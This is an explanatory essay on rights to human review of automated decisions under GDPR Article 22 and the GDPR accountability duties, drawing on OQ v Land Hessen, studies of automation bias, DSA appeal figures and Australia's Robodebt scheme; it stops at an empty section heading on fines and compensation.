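# Accountability duties and individual review rights for automated decisions

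## What is an automated decision, and what does a right of review give?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse credit, employers to sift job applications, and public bodies to award or stop benefits. The law in many countries lets the person affected ask for an individual review, which is a fresh look at that one decision, usually by a human with the power to change it. The law may also require the organisation behind the system, for instance, to assess it before use or to check its results. The organisation owes these system duties whether or not anyone complains.

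The leading European case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the CJEU, the EU's highest court. A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely consumers are to pay their debts. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors went into the score and how they were weighted. It added that its clients made the actual lending decisions.

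Her refusal raises the questions of whether the decision was right and whether the system that produced it is sound. The decision may be wrong because one of the entries was an error or because she had an explanation that no data field could hold. The system may be unsound because its factors predict repayment badly or because the threshold (the score at which the outcome switches from yes to no) is so high that lenders refuse thousands of people who would have repaid. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, since a sound system still makes some wrong decisions and a badly set one can process every file without error.

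### Article 22 of the GDPR

The best-known right of review in this field is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is "based solely on automated processing" and that either has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly" affects them.

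The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of national data protection authorities in the EU before the GDPR, gave examples of serious effects in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised February 2018). Cancelling a contract, denying housing benefit and refusing entry to a country are legal effects. Decisions on credit, health services, jobs and university places can have similarly significant effects. Most targeted advertising does not, though repeated adverts for high-interest loans aimed at someone in financial trouble might.

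Under the second paragraph, the rule does not apply in three situations: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The Working Party reads "necessary" strictly, so an organisation cannot rely on the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work as well. A large number of cases can still justify automation. For example, an employer with tens of thousands of applicants for one post may have no practical way to draw up a shortlist without an automatic first sift.

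The article's third paragraph provides for individual review. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, it must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller (the organisation that decides why and how it uses the data), to put their point of view and to contest the decision. Where it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU has held that these include at least the same rights. The article does not set a standard for how thorough the human review must be or require a reviewer independent of the people who run the system. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. However, a separate provision, Article 15, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

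The article's last paragraph allows controllers to base solely automated decisions on sensitive data, such as health, ethnic origin or religion, only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. Safeguards are required in both cases. The article remains in force in the EU at the end of 2026, although the European Commission has proposed rewording the contract exception, as Vorniceanu (2026) reports in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*. The United Kingdom has replaced its own copy of the article.

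The idea is much older than the GDPR. France's 1978 data protection act barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile, and barred administrations and companies from basing one solely on such a profile. The EU adopted the second rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which each member state then wrote into national law. Article 15 covered only decisions that evaluated aspects of a person, such as creditworthiness or conduct at work. The GDPR dropped that limit, added the consent exception and the paragraph on sensitive data, and made human intervention a minimum safeguard.

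Lawyers long disagreed about whether this rule is a right that the person has to invoke or a ban with exceptions. If it is a right, an organisation may automate until somebody objects. The word "right" supports this reading, as does the article's place in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object. If it is a ban, an organisation breaks it as soon as it takes an unauthorised decision, even if the person never finds out. The Working Party took this second view. It argued that recital 71, by listing the cases in which such decisions "should be allowed", implies that the rest are not, and that a ban protects people who take no action. The consent exception also supports a ban, since it would be odd to need explicit consent for something that was lawful until the person objected. This reading was not new. The law firm Allen & Overy, in *WP29 draft guidelines on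 profiling and automated decision making under the GDPR*, compared it to the way some member states had implemented the 1995 Directive.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* the CJEU held that Article 22 of the GDPR contains "a prohibition in principle", which applies without anyone having to invoke it individually. The Court gave very little reasoning on this point but relied on it later in the judgment, so the matter is largely settled within the EU. The prohibition works rather like a system duty, because the controller needs a valid exception before it takes its first decision. Only the safeguards in Article 22(3) depend on someone asking for them.

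### What makes human involvement meaningful

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a human takes a real part before the decision is made, the article does not apply, and neither does its right to human intervention afterwards. A rejected applicant can therefore claim a second look under this article if a machine made the decision under the contract exception, but not if an employee properly considered the file.

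This gives organisations a reason to put a human in the process for show, but the Working Party said that a controller cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement". If staff routinely apply the computer's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. For oversight to be more than a token gesture, the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The Working Party also told controllers to record in their data protection impact assessment (DPIA) how far humans take part and at what stage. The GDPR requires this written risk assessment before high-risk uses of personal data.

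Those tests are short, and the Dutch data protection authority has tried to make them usable in an office. Much of its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, March 2025), concerns what a person can see that the computer cannot. A misplaced comma may make an ordinary amount look like fraud, but a person would spot the typing error. An empty address field may look suspicious when the applicant has a protected address. Human involvement may not count as meaningful at all if the assessor is allowed to look only at the data the algorithm used and cannot add anything.

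The rest of the draft deals with pressures on the assessor, including automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily. A risk score in red suggests guilt, and whatever appears first on the screen tends to influence the assessor's judgment. The regulator suggests having assessors decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer, or mixing randomly chosen people in with those the algorithm flagged, so that assessors can't assume everyone they review was flagged. Assessors also need enough time, though the regulator declines to set a minimum, and they must be able to change a decision in practice. In one of the regulator's examples, a manager sees at once that an alert about poor performance is attached to the wrong employee, but has never been told how to change anything in the system.

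The draft acknowledges that people have their own biases and sometimes distrust an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. Its advice rests on the 2018 guidelines, academic literature, some court decisions and the experience of the regulator's staff, so it is better read as informed judgment than as a tested method. It was written for the human who takes part before a decision, not for review afterwards, though it considers the same points relevant to both.

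The final version followed in July 2025. In its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens describes the document as practical help and says that it leaves open when an outcome is a "decision" and when it affects someone "significantly". According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the document includes continuing checks on measures such as the override rate, the share of the algorithm's outputs that assessors reject. These checks cover the whole process, and an organisation can run them even if nobody complains.

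### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The CJEU reasoned that accepting this argument would leave a gap in legal protection for people in OQ's position. SCHUFA would not have to give them information about the logic of the score, because it had taken no decision. The lender might have to, but would generally not have that information. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

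The Court therefore read "decision" broadly enough to cover the calculation of the score itself. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score is insufficient. Given that finding, the score plays "a determining role", and producing it is already an automated decision about the person if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Such scoring is unlawful unless an exception applies. The only possible exception was a German provision on credit scoring, and the referring court had serious doubts about it because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether the provision qualified.

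The judgment leaves much room for argument about what "strongly" means. The test is easily met if a lender follows the score in "almost all cases", but it is harder to apply to a lender that weighs the score against income, savings and a conversation with the applicant. The judgment is also in some tension with the guidelines, under which a decision falls outside Article 22 if a human really considers the case. According to a paper before the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, the judgment applies even where a human takes the final decision, provided that the outcome depends mainly on the score. The two tests probably agree more often than they seem to, because a loan officer who follows the score in nearly every case is unlikely to be exercising much influence, and one who often departs from it is not drawing on it strongly. The judgment clearly changes who is accountable, since the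 company that builds the score can now owe duties directly to people with whom it has no contract.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Answering for a system can mean several things. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* gives a narrow definition that suits this subject well. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

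OQ's case fits the model. SCHUFA was the actor and the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse was the forum. OQ complained in October 2018, and in June 2020 the commissioner declined to order SCHUFA to do anything. She challenged that refusal in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, a second forum that could review it in full. An Article 22 review fits less well, because the reviewer works for the controller and the applicant can argue but cannot impose anything. Such a review becomes accountability in Bovens's sense only because the applicant can take the matter to a regulator or a court.

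Responsibility is the assignment of a task or an outcome to a named person or organisation, who then has to answer for it. English speakers often blur "responsibility" and "accountability", but Bovens (2007) points out in *New Forms of Accountability and EU-Governance* that Dutch has a separate term for each. Liability is legal exposure to a penalty or a claim for compensation. At a bank, the head of credit risk might be responsible for the threshold, the bank accountable to the regulator for it, and the bank also liable to a customer if the threshold was unlawful and caused her a loss. A company can pay compensation without ever explaining itself, or give a full account when it owes no money.

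*An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats accountability as something that happens mainly after the event. Many system duties apply earlier, when an organisation tests a model or records who approved it. These duties matter to accountability largely because they establish in advance who will have to explain a decision and give that person information to explain it with.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone who scores below 600, and one applicant scores 580 because her file contains a stranger's unpaid bill. A reviewer can find the bill, remove it and reverse the refusal, whereas a check of average accuracy would not have identified her case. Suppose instead that the lender set the 600 threshold using repayment data from a recession, and that most people who score between 560 and 600 today would repay. Each of them can ask for a review, but a reviewer who compares an accurate score with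 the approved threshold may correctly confirm the refusal. Someone has to look at the refusals together to see the mistake. In both cases, people who don't ask for a review stay refused unless the lender has a duty to check without being asked.

The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has pressed for duties of this kind in the public sector. In its October 2024 advice on Article 22, it wrote that public bodies must investigate and address the risk of discrimination before they use automated risk selection, and must reassess that risk periodically; they may then select cases automatically for meaningful human assessment (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). According to a note to the state secretary, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025), the regulator asked the tax administration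 in August 2025 for a plan to test its selection tools, rather than any one taxpayer's file, against Article 22 and other rules.

The CJEU held that a national law authorising solely automated decisions must provide both kinds of protection. The law must oblige the controller to use appropriate statistical methods, minimise the risk of error and prevent discriminatory effects, and it must give each person the right to human intervention and to challenge the result.

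## How well does review of single decisions correct errors?

A right to human intervention corrects a mistake only if the person affected learns of the decision, suspects it is wrong and asks for a review, and the reviewer then notices the mistake and changes the outcome. Some cases drop out at each step.

The office uses an automated system to decide 100,000 claims a year. Of the claimants, 90,000 qualify for the benefit and 10,000 do not. The system refuses 4,500 people who qualify and pays 2,000 who don't.

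| | Paid | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 85,500 | 4,500 | 90,000 |
| Ineligible | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 87,500 | 12,500 | 100,000 |

Wrong refusals affect only 5% of the people who qualify, but they make up 36% of all refusals. If 10% of the wrongly refused ask for a review and 70% of those requests succeed, the office receives 450 justified requests and corrects 315 errors. The other 4,185 people go without money they qualify for.

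Review has corrected 7% of the 4,500 wrong refusals. Better reviewers would not raise that figure much, because even if they never missed a mistake, they would correct only 450. To correct half of the wrong refusals at the reviewers' current success rate, the office would need about 71% of the people wrongly refused to ask for a review. The 2,000 people it pays by mistake have no reason to ask for one. Moving the system's threshold would change the number of both kinds of error, but a reviewer deciding a single case cannot do that.

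The 10% and 70% figures are assumptions. Real data exist for some of the steps, but rarely for all of them in the same system.

### Who finds out, and who asks

People are not always aware of automated decisions about them, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data. A job applicant who assumes that a manager read her CV will not think to ask for human intervention under Article 22.

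Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws and guidelines. Twenty of them restrict solely automated decisions, and twelve explicitly let the person request human review afterwards. Green objects that this right puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many of them lack the means or knowledge to use it, and a remedy can come too late to prevent the damage. He supports this objection with legal scholarship, not with counts of the people who requested review.

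Some of the largest counts of reviewed decisions come from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024. Users can challenge an online platform's decision to remove a post, reduce its visibility or suspend an account. They can complain to the platform for free and can also go to an independent out-of-court body. These are not Article 22 reviews, and people made some of the original decisions, but few other review systems publish numbers on this scale.

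Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms disclosed outcomes for 45.3 million complaints and rejected about 27.6 million of them. In the same six months, users took 14,989 disputes to an out-of-court body, roughly one for every 1,800 rejected complaints.

Lack of awareness explains part of that gap. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) reports that most people in the EU did not know the out-of-court bodies existed when they opened in 2024. Hughes runs one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, and has an interest in more people using it, but his figures show demand growing as word spread. The centre received 23 cases on its first day in November 2024 and 128 from individuals on one day in May 2026. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of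 the DSA*, which an outside contractor completed in 2026, also lists how platforms tell users about this route as one of five problem areas.

People may also not request a review because a deleted comment isn't worth an argument, or because platforms may suspend users who keep filing plainly unfounded complaints. Platforms did so 1.65 million times in the half-year that Maynard examined, and YouTube accounted for more than nine in ten of these suspensions. A refused benefit matters far more than a comment, so a larger share of people might challenge it. But those who need the money most may be ill, in debt or unsure of the language, and may find a formal request harder than most people do.

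### Whether the reviewer notices the mistake

A review takes place after the computer has given its answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested how seeing such an answer first affects a person's judgment. They gave 150 people in Spain the witness statements in three criminal cases and asked whether each defendant's probability of guilt was high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system was right about two cases and wrong about the third. One group saw its assessment before judging, and the other group judged first.

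In the case the system got wrong, 66.2% of those who judged first answered correctly, against 36.8% of those who had seen the AI's assessment. When the system was right, however, 63.2% of those who saw its assessment first judged both cases correctly, against 35.1% of those who had to work alone.

Judging first did not protect people for long. Once they saw the wrong assessment and had to confirm or change it, 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Few people in either group endorsed the error. Of the 150 people in total, 25 did so and 67 chose "medium", an option that a reviewer who must pay or refuse does not have. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used a guilt scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence and the system to guilt, the average rating was 28.2 among people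 who had seen the system's view and 18.1 among those who had not.

Experts are also prone to automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell sharply when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. Some groups are less susceptible. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and recorded automation bias in 9.0% of the public and 3.9% of the cadets. But the cadets were no more likely than the public to accept correct advice.

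A low rate of disagreement in a real office is harder to interpret. Agudo and colleagues cite reports on RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prison officials use to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. Officials depart from its assessment 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the inmates it rates as high risk reoffend. That does not prove that the officials are careless, since 18% could still be well above the rate for other inmates. But the tool does not display its accuracy, and the officials probably don't know the figure.

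Letting a person adjust a recommendation can make it slightly less accurate. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant received a recommendation from either a statistical model or another person, and the researchers had matched the two for accuracy. One group had to submit the recommendation unchanged, and the other could adjust it. The average error was 17.4 percentiles in the first group and 18.0 in the second.

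The participants changed 63% of the recommendations, so they were not simply approving them. But they changed only 60% of the worst recommendations, which were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors, and they made smaller corrections to the worst ones. The difference in overall accuracy is modest, and most of the participants had no experience of the task. The more worrying result is that large mistakes did not stand out to them, because people hope that human reviewers will catch gross errors.

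The participants saw exactly the facts that the model had used and received no feedback, so they had little basis for spotting its errors. A reviewer who rereads the same fields is in a similar position. Applicants who ask for a review often bring new evidence, such as proof that an unpaid bill on their file belongs to someone else, but the experiment does not test how well people use such evidence.

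Green's survey of the evidence on human oversight is broader and more pessimistic. He concludes that the vast majority of research finds that people cannot reliably judge the quality of an algorithm's output, and that their overrides usually make decisions worse. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and so detained more people, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. However, one evaluation found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of neglect.

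Green infers that human intervention after a decision is also unlikely to improve it. This inference is weaker than his evidence on staff who work alongside a tool, because a judge who overrides a score can lock up someone the tool would have released, whereas a reviewer of a refused benefit will normally either leave the claimant where she was or help her. The reviewer may occasionally award the benefit to someone who does not qualify. Still, the research gives good reason to expect reviewers to miss many errors, so the 70% success rate in the invented office may be too high where claimants bring no new facts.

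The evidence is limited because, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, most empirical work on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. These tasks also need a right answer to score people against. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) observes that decisions such as college admissions often have no single correct answer because they weigh criteria that have no common measure, so accuracy scores are little help in judging how well people review them.

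### Whether the outcome changes

A reviewer can spot a problem and still leave the decision unchanged. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and some had advice from one that used both. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

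The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Those working alone tended to favour women, while those with the discriminatory system favoured men. The warning did not prevent this. Follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that they followed the system because they saw their role as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer instructions on when to override the system. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the same research centre, calls for a shift from individual oversight to measures that cover the whole organisation.

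The EDPS notes that staff may also leave a recommendation in place because they fear trouble if they override it and it later proves correct. Lack of time is another constraint. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses "quasi-automation" for systems in which people are present only as a rubber stamp. One of his examples is border control, where a guard in the EU has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, by a 2014 estimate. The volume of cases can also limit review time on online platforms. TikTok alone decided 15.4 million complaints in the second half of 2025, or about 84,000 a day.

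Yet platforms often reverse their decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed against 165 million decisions since the law took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of them. Maynard's rate for the second half of 2025 is higher, at 39.1%, and it varies widely between services. YouTube reversed 9.6% of the decisions that users complained about, TikTok 46.2%, Amazon 67.1% and the online retailer SHEIN 93.5%.

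These reversal rates are not error rates. They cover only people who complained, who probably had better cases than those who did not. A marketplace may also restore a product because the seller has since sent a missing document, and the original removal may have been correct. A low reversal rate could mean that the decisions were accurate, that the complaints were weak, or that reviewers upheld decisions without properly checking them.

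The reversal rate is a poor measure of the errors that remain, as the invented benefits office shows. Suppose 400 people whom the office rightly refused also ask for a review, and all of them fail. The office then handles 850 requests and reverses 315 decisions, a rate of 37%. If only a tenth as many people in each group asked, the rate would still be 37%, but the office would correct about 32 errors instead of 315.

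Independence seems to make a difference, though it is unclear from the figures how much. By the Commission's count, out-of-court bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the Facebook, Instagram and TikTok cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Maynard finds that, across all the largest platforms, 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes decided in the second half of 2025 went against the platform. He notes that these bodies may receive stronger cases, or platforms may be too lenient with themselves. Platforms have to engage with the bodies in good faith but are not bound by their decisions, so a user can win and still not get the post back.

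### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, reviewers found the error and changed the outcome, but the system continued to operate unchanged. From 2015, the department that paid social security benefits compared the earnings recipients had reported with annual income figures from the tax office. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, the system divided the annual figure evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual earnings in each fortnight.

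That method gives wrong results for people with uneven earnings. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging gave her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the system treated her as earning while she claimed and billed her for an overpayment that never happened. She had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier.

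Some recipients took their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review the department's decisions in full. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and long-serving member of the tribunal, set aside a debt, ruling that averaged income did not prove that the person owed anything. He ruled the same way in further cases that year, and other members made similar rulings.

The department accepted each result and did not appeal to the tribunal's upper level, which would have published a decision on whether the method was lawful. The first-level decisions were private and settled only the debt in question, so the next person to receive a bill could not find them or rely on them. The system kept issuing debts by the same method.

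Only court action stopped the scheme. The government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone in November 2019, days before it conceded in the Federal Court that the debt of one recipient, Deanna Amato, was not valid. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this. In its 2023 report, the royal commission into the scheme criticised the department for failing to act on the tribunal's rulings.

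Challenges to other public systems have taken even longer. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reports that a dispute over how Arkansas allocated home care lasted seven years and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal lasted eight. Both ended with the authorities abandoning the system. A challenge to Idaho's disability payments has run for more than 14 years. Public interest groups took part in all of these cases alongside the people affected.

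### What review does achieve

Review can give the person who wins everything she wanted. The 315 successful claimants in the invented office get their money, and Robodebt recipients who won at the tribunal no longer owed the debt. Platforms have reversed almost 50 million decisions under the DSA, and many of the affected users had no practical way to recover an account or a post through a court.

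People also seem to value the right to review for reasons beyond the errors it corrects. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hypothetical hiring systems whose features varied at random. A right to human review after a rejection made a system 15.6 percentage points more likely to be chosen, while an independent audit for bias added 6.8 points. Involving a human in the original decision added 27.2 points, almost as much as cutting the wrongful rejection rate for qualified applicants from 30% to 10%.

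Participants valued a second look about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified people. If they had wanted it only to correct mistakes, they should have valued it more at the higher error rate. Wang and colleagues take this as consistent with people valuing fair procedure partly for its own sake. But the descriptions didn't mention how well the second look worked, so participants may have assumed that an employer with a bad system would also run a bad review. These were also choices in a survey, which may not match what people do after a real rejection.

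Green argues that a promise of human oversight creates a false sense of security, which makes it easier for a government to adopt a poor algorithm and blame front-line staff when it fails. An experiment by Sele and Chugunova partly fits this concern. Most participants thought a human should almost always monitor important automated decisions, although human adjustments had made the experiment's predictions less accurate.

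Review also gives the organisation information it may not get any other way. A claimant who contests a refusal explains what the system got wrong, and a reviewer who agrees puts the reason on record. In his first ruling, Carney correctly explained to the department the flaw in its method, more than two and a half years before it stopped using that method. The department could legally have applied his reasoning to everyone else it had billed.

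## What does the accountability principle in data protection law already require?

Robodebt recipients had to disprove the debts that the system raised against them. The GDPR instead puts the burden on the organisation using the data. An EU benefits office that treated averaged income as someone's actual earnings would have to be able to show that its figures were accurate, even if nobody contested a debt.

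Article 5(1) of the GDPR sets out six principles for the use of personal data. The controller must use data lawfully, fairly and transparently, collect them for specified purposes, take no more than those purposes need, keep them accurate, store them no longer than necessary and protect them. Under the accountability principle in Article 5(2), the controller is responsible for complying with these principles and must "be able to demonstrate compliance" with them.

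Accountability in Article 5(2) of the GDPR has a slightly different meaning from the one Bovens gives it, a relationship between an actor and a forum that can question it. The controller must have evidence of its compliance ready, but it has to produce that evidence only if a data protection authority or a court asks, which may never happen.

### The duties applied to one lender

Chapter IV of the GDPR turns the accountability principle into specific duties. These would apply, for example, to a lender that buys scores from a separate company, refuses everyone who scores below 600, and sends out the refusals without any human involvement.

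Article 24 requires the controller to adopt technical and organisational measures to ensure compliance and be able to prove it. The measures must suit the processing and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. The lender might write a policy on who may change the scoring rules, set up a routine for separating mixed-up credit files and keep test results showing that the routine works. Its managers would see these documents and the authority could demand them, but a refused applicant has no general right to them. The controller must also review its measures and update them "where necessary", though Article 24 sets no fixed interval. If the lender chose 600 using repayment data from a recession, Article 24 arguably gives it a reason to review that choice once the economy recovers.

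Article 25 applies earlier, when the controller is still choosing how the processing will work. The controller has to build the data protection principles into the design and set the defaults so that the system uses only the data it needs. For the lender, this means deciding which fields the scoring company should send, leaving out the rest and giving staff a way to correct wrong entries. The lender would explain these choices in design notes, mostly for developers, but also for the authority if it asks.

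The duties that the lender and the scoring company owe each other depend on who decides why and how to use the data. If they design the score together, they are joint controllers, and Article 26 requires an arrangement that divides the duties between them, such as who answers requests for information. They must make the essence of this arrangement available to applicants, who can exercise their rights against either company regardless of its terms. If the scoring company only runs the lender's model on the lender's instructions, it is a processor. Article 28 then requires a contract that holds it to those instructions and lets the lender audit it. Applicants would not normally see that contract.

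A company like SCHUFA, which builds its own score and sells it to many clients, may be a separate controller for its part of the work. If so, neither article obliges it and the lender to agree on anything, including who checks whether 600 is a sensible threshold for that score. However, the CJEU defines joint control broadly. It repeated in *Russmedia* (2025) that companies can be joint controllers without a common decision if their separate decisions complement each other and each has a tangible effect on the processing. The lender and the scoring company might therefore share control of some of the processing without having planned to.

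Article 30 requires a written record of processing activities, which the authority can ask to see. The lender's entry would name the company and its data protection officer, and give the purpose of the processing, the kinds of people and data involved, and who receives the data.

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) wherever a controller systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on the result. This clearly covers automatic loan refusals. The lender must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks to applicants and the measures that address them. One such risk is that a credit file combines the debts of two people with the same name. The lender must also ask its data protection officer for advice and, "where appropriate",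 seek the views of the people affected. Later, it must check whether it is following the assessment, at least when the risk changes.

Applicants may never see the DPIA, because the GDPR does not oblige the lender to publish it. The authority sees it on request or through prior consultation. Under Article 36, the lender must consult the authority before it starts processing if the assessment shows that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can extend this by six weeks. But the lender first judges how much risk remains, so a lender that overestimates its safeguards can fail to consult the authority when it should.

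Articles 37 to 39 concern the data protection officer. Public bodies need one, as do organisations whose core activities involve regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale, which probably includes this lender. The officer advises the organisation, monitors its compliance, deals with the authority and reports to top management, which may not instruct the officer on how to do the job. Applicants can contact the officer directly. The officer cannot also set the lender's threshold. Bristows' *A busy CJEU* reports that the Court held in *X-FAB Dresden* that an officer may not take on tasks that involve deciding the objectives and methods of processing, because that would undermine the officer's independence. The lender therefore needs someone else to answer for the threshold of 600, and none of these articles requires it to name that person.

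### What a controller has to prove

The CJEU has given the principle much of its force by placing the burden of proof on data controllers. The leading case, *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), began when hackers broke into the Bulgarian tax agency's database. A woman sought compensation for her fear that someone would misuse her data, and a court in Sofia dismissed the claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures. The CJEU held that the agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate. It based this on Articles 5(2), 24 and 32 of the GDPR, and reasoned that the right to compensation would lose much of its effect if the people affected bore the burden.

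The Court also held that a successful attack does not by itself show that the security was poor, since the GDPR requires controllers to manage risk, not eliminate it. A national court must examine the content of the measures, how the controller applied them and their practical effects, as well as how the controller intended to meet its obligations. The court does not always need an expert's report, and it may not treat one as automatically settling the question.

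That case was about security. Earlier the same year, in *Bundesrepublik Deutschland (Boîte electronique judiciaire)* (2023), the Court had stated that the controller bears the burden of proving compliance with each of the principles in Article 5(1). So if an applicant sues because the lender refused her credit over a stranger's unpaid bill, the lender should have to show that it took reasonable steps to keep its data accurate, and a written policy that nobody followed would not be enough.

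The badly chosen threshold is a harder case. The lender may be able to prove that it has accurate data, a clear purpose and a sound legal basis, yet still refuse thousands of people who would have repaid. Fairness is the most obvious principle left, but it is uncertain whether a cut-off that is merely too cautious breaches it. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems*, cite scholars who read the accuracy principle as covering a system's outputs as well as its inputs. On that reading the lender would have more to justify, but a score can predict repayment accurately even when the threshold is in the wrong place.

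*Bundesrepublik Deutschland* also shows the limits of the accountability duties. Germany's migration office had rejected an asylum application on the basis of an electronic file. The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which also heard OQ's case, asked the office for its record of processing and for the joint controllers' arrangement covering the electronic mailbox that carried the file to the court. The office did not produce a complete record or any arrangement. The court wanted to know whether this made the processing unlawful, which would give the applicant a right to have the data erased or their use restricted. If so, it thought it might have to annul the rejection.

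The CJEU held that failing to keep a record of processing does not make the processing unlawful. Processing is lawful if it rests on one of the grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR, such as consent, a contract or a public task, and complies with related rules, such as those on sensitive data. Keeping a record is not one of those grounds. The duties in Articles 26 and 30 belong to the chapter on general obligations, and breaches of them carry a lower maximum fine than breaches of the principles. The Court added that a missing record does not in itself show that the controller has infringed anyone's rights.

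The same reasoning probably applies to a missing DPIA, since the duty to carry one out is in the same chapter and carries the same level of fine, though the Court did not decide that point. If so, an applicant who discovers that the lender never carried out a DPIA could complain to the authority, but could not have her data erased for that reason alone. Missing paperwork can still hurt the lender, which bears the burden of proof and may have no other way to show that it followed the principles.

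*Russmedia* shows that the principle can require action before anyone complains. An anonymous user of a Romanian online marketplace posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. After she notified the marketplace, the advertisement remained on other websites that had copied it. The CJEU held that the operator was a joint controller and so had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, verify that the advertiser was the person described, and refuse publication if that person had not explicitly consented and no other exception applied. It had to provide for these checks from the time it designed the service.

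A lender cannot assume that the same list of checks applies to it, because the ruling depended on the data being sensitive and on the danger of putting them online. The Court's general reasoning is easier to apply to lenders. The Court read Articles 5(2) and 24 as requiring steps to prevent infringements, so offering to correct a mixed-up credit file on request would not by itself satisfy them. It also treated the operator as a controller partly because the operator set parameters for how advertisements reach their audience.

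### Orders, fines and compensation

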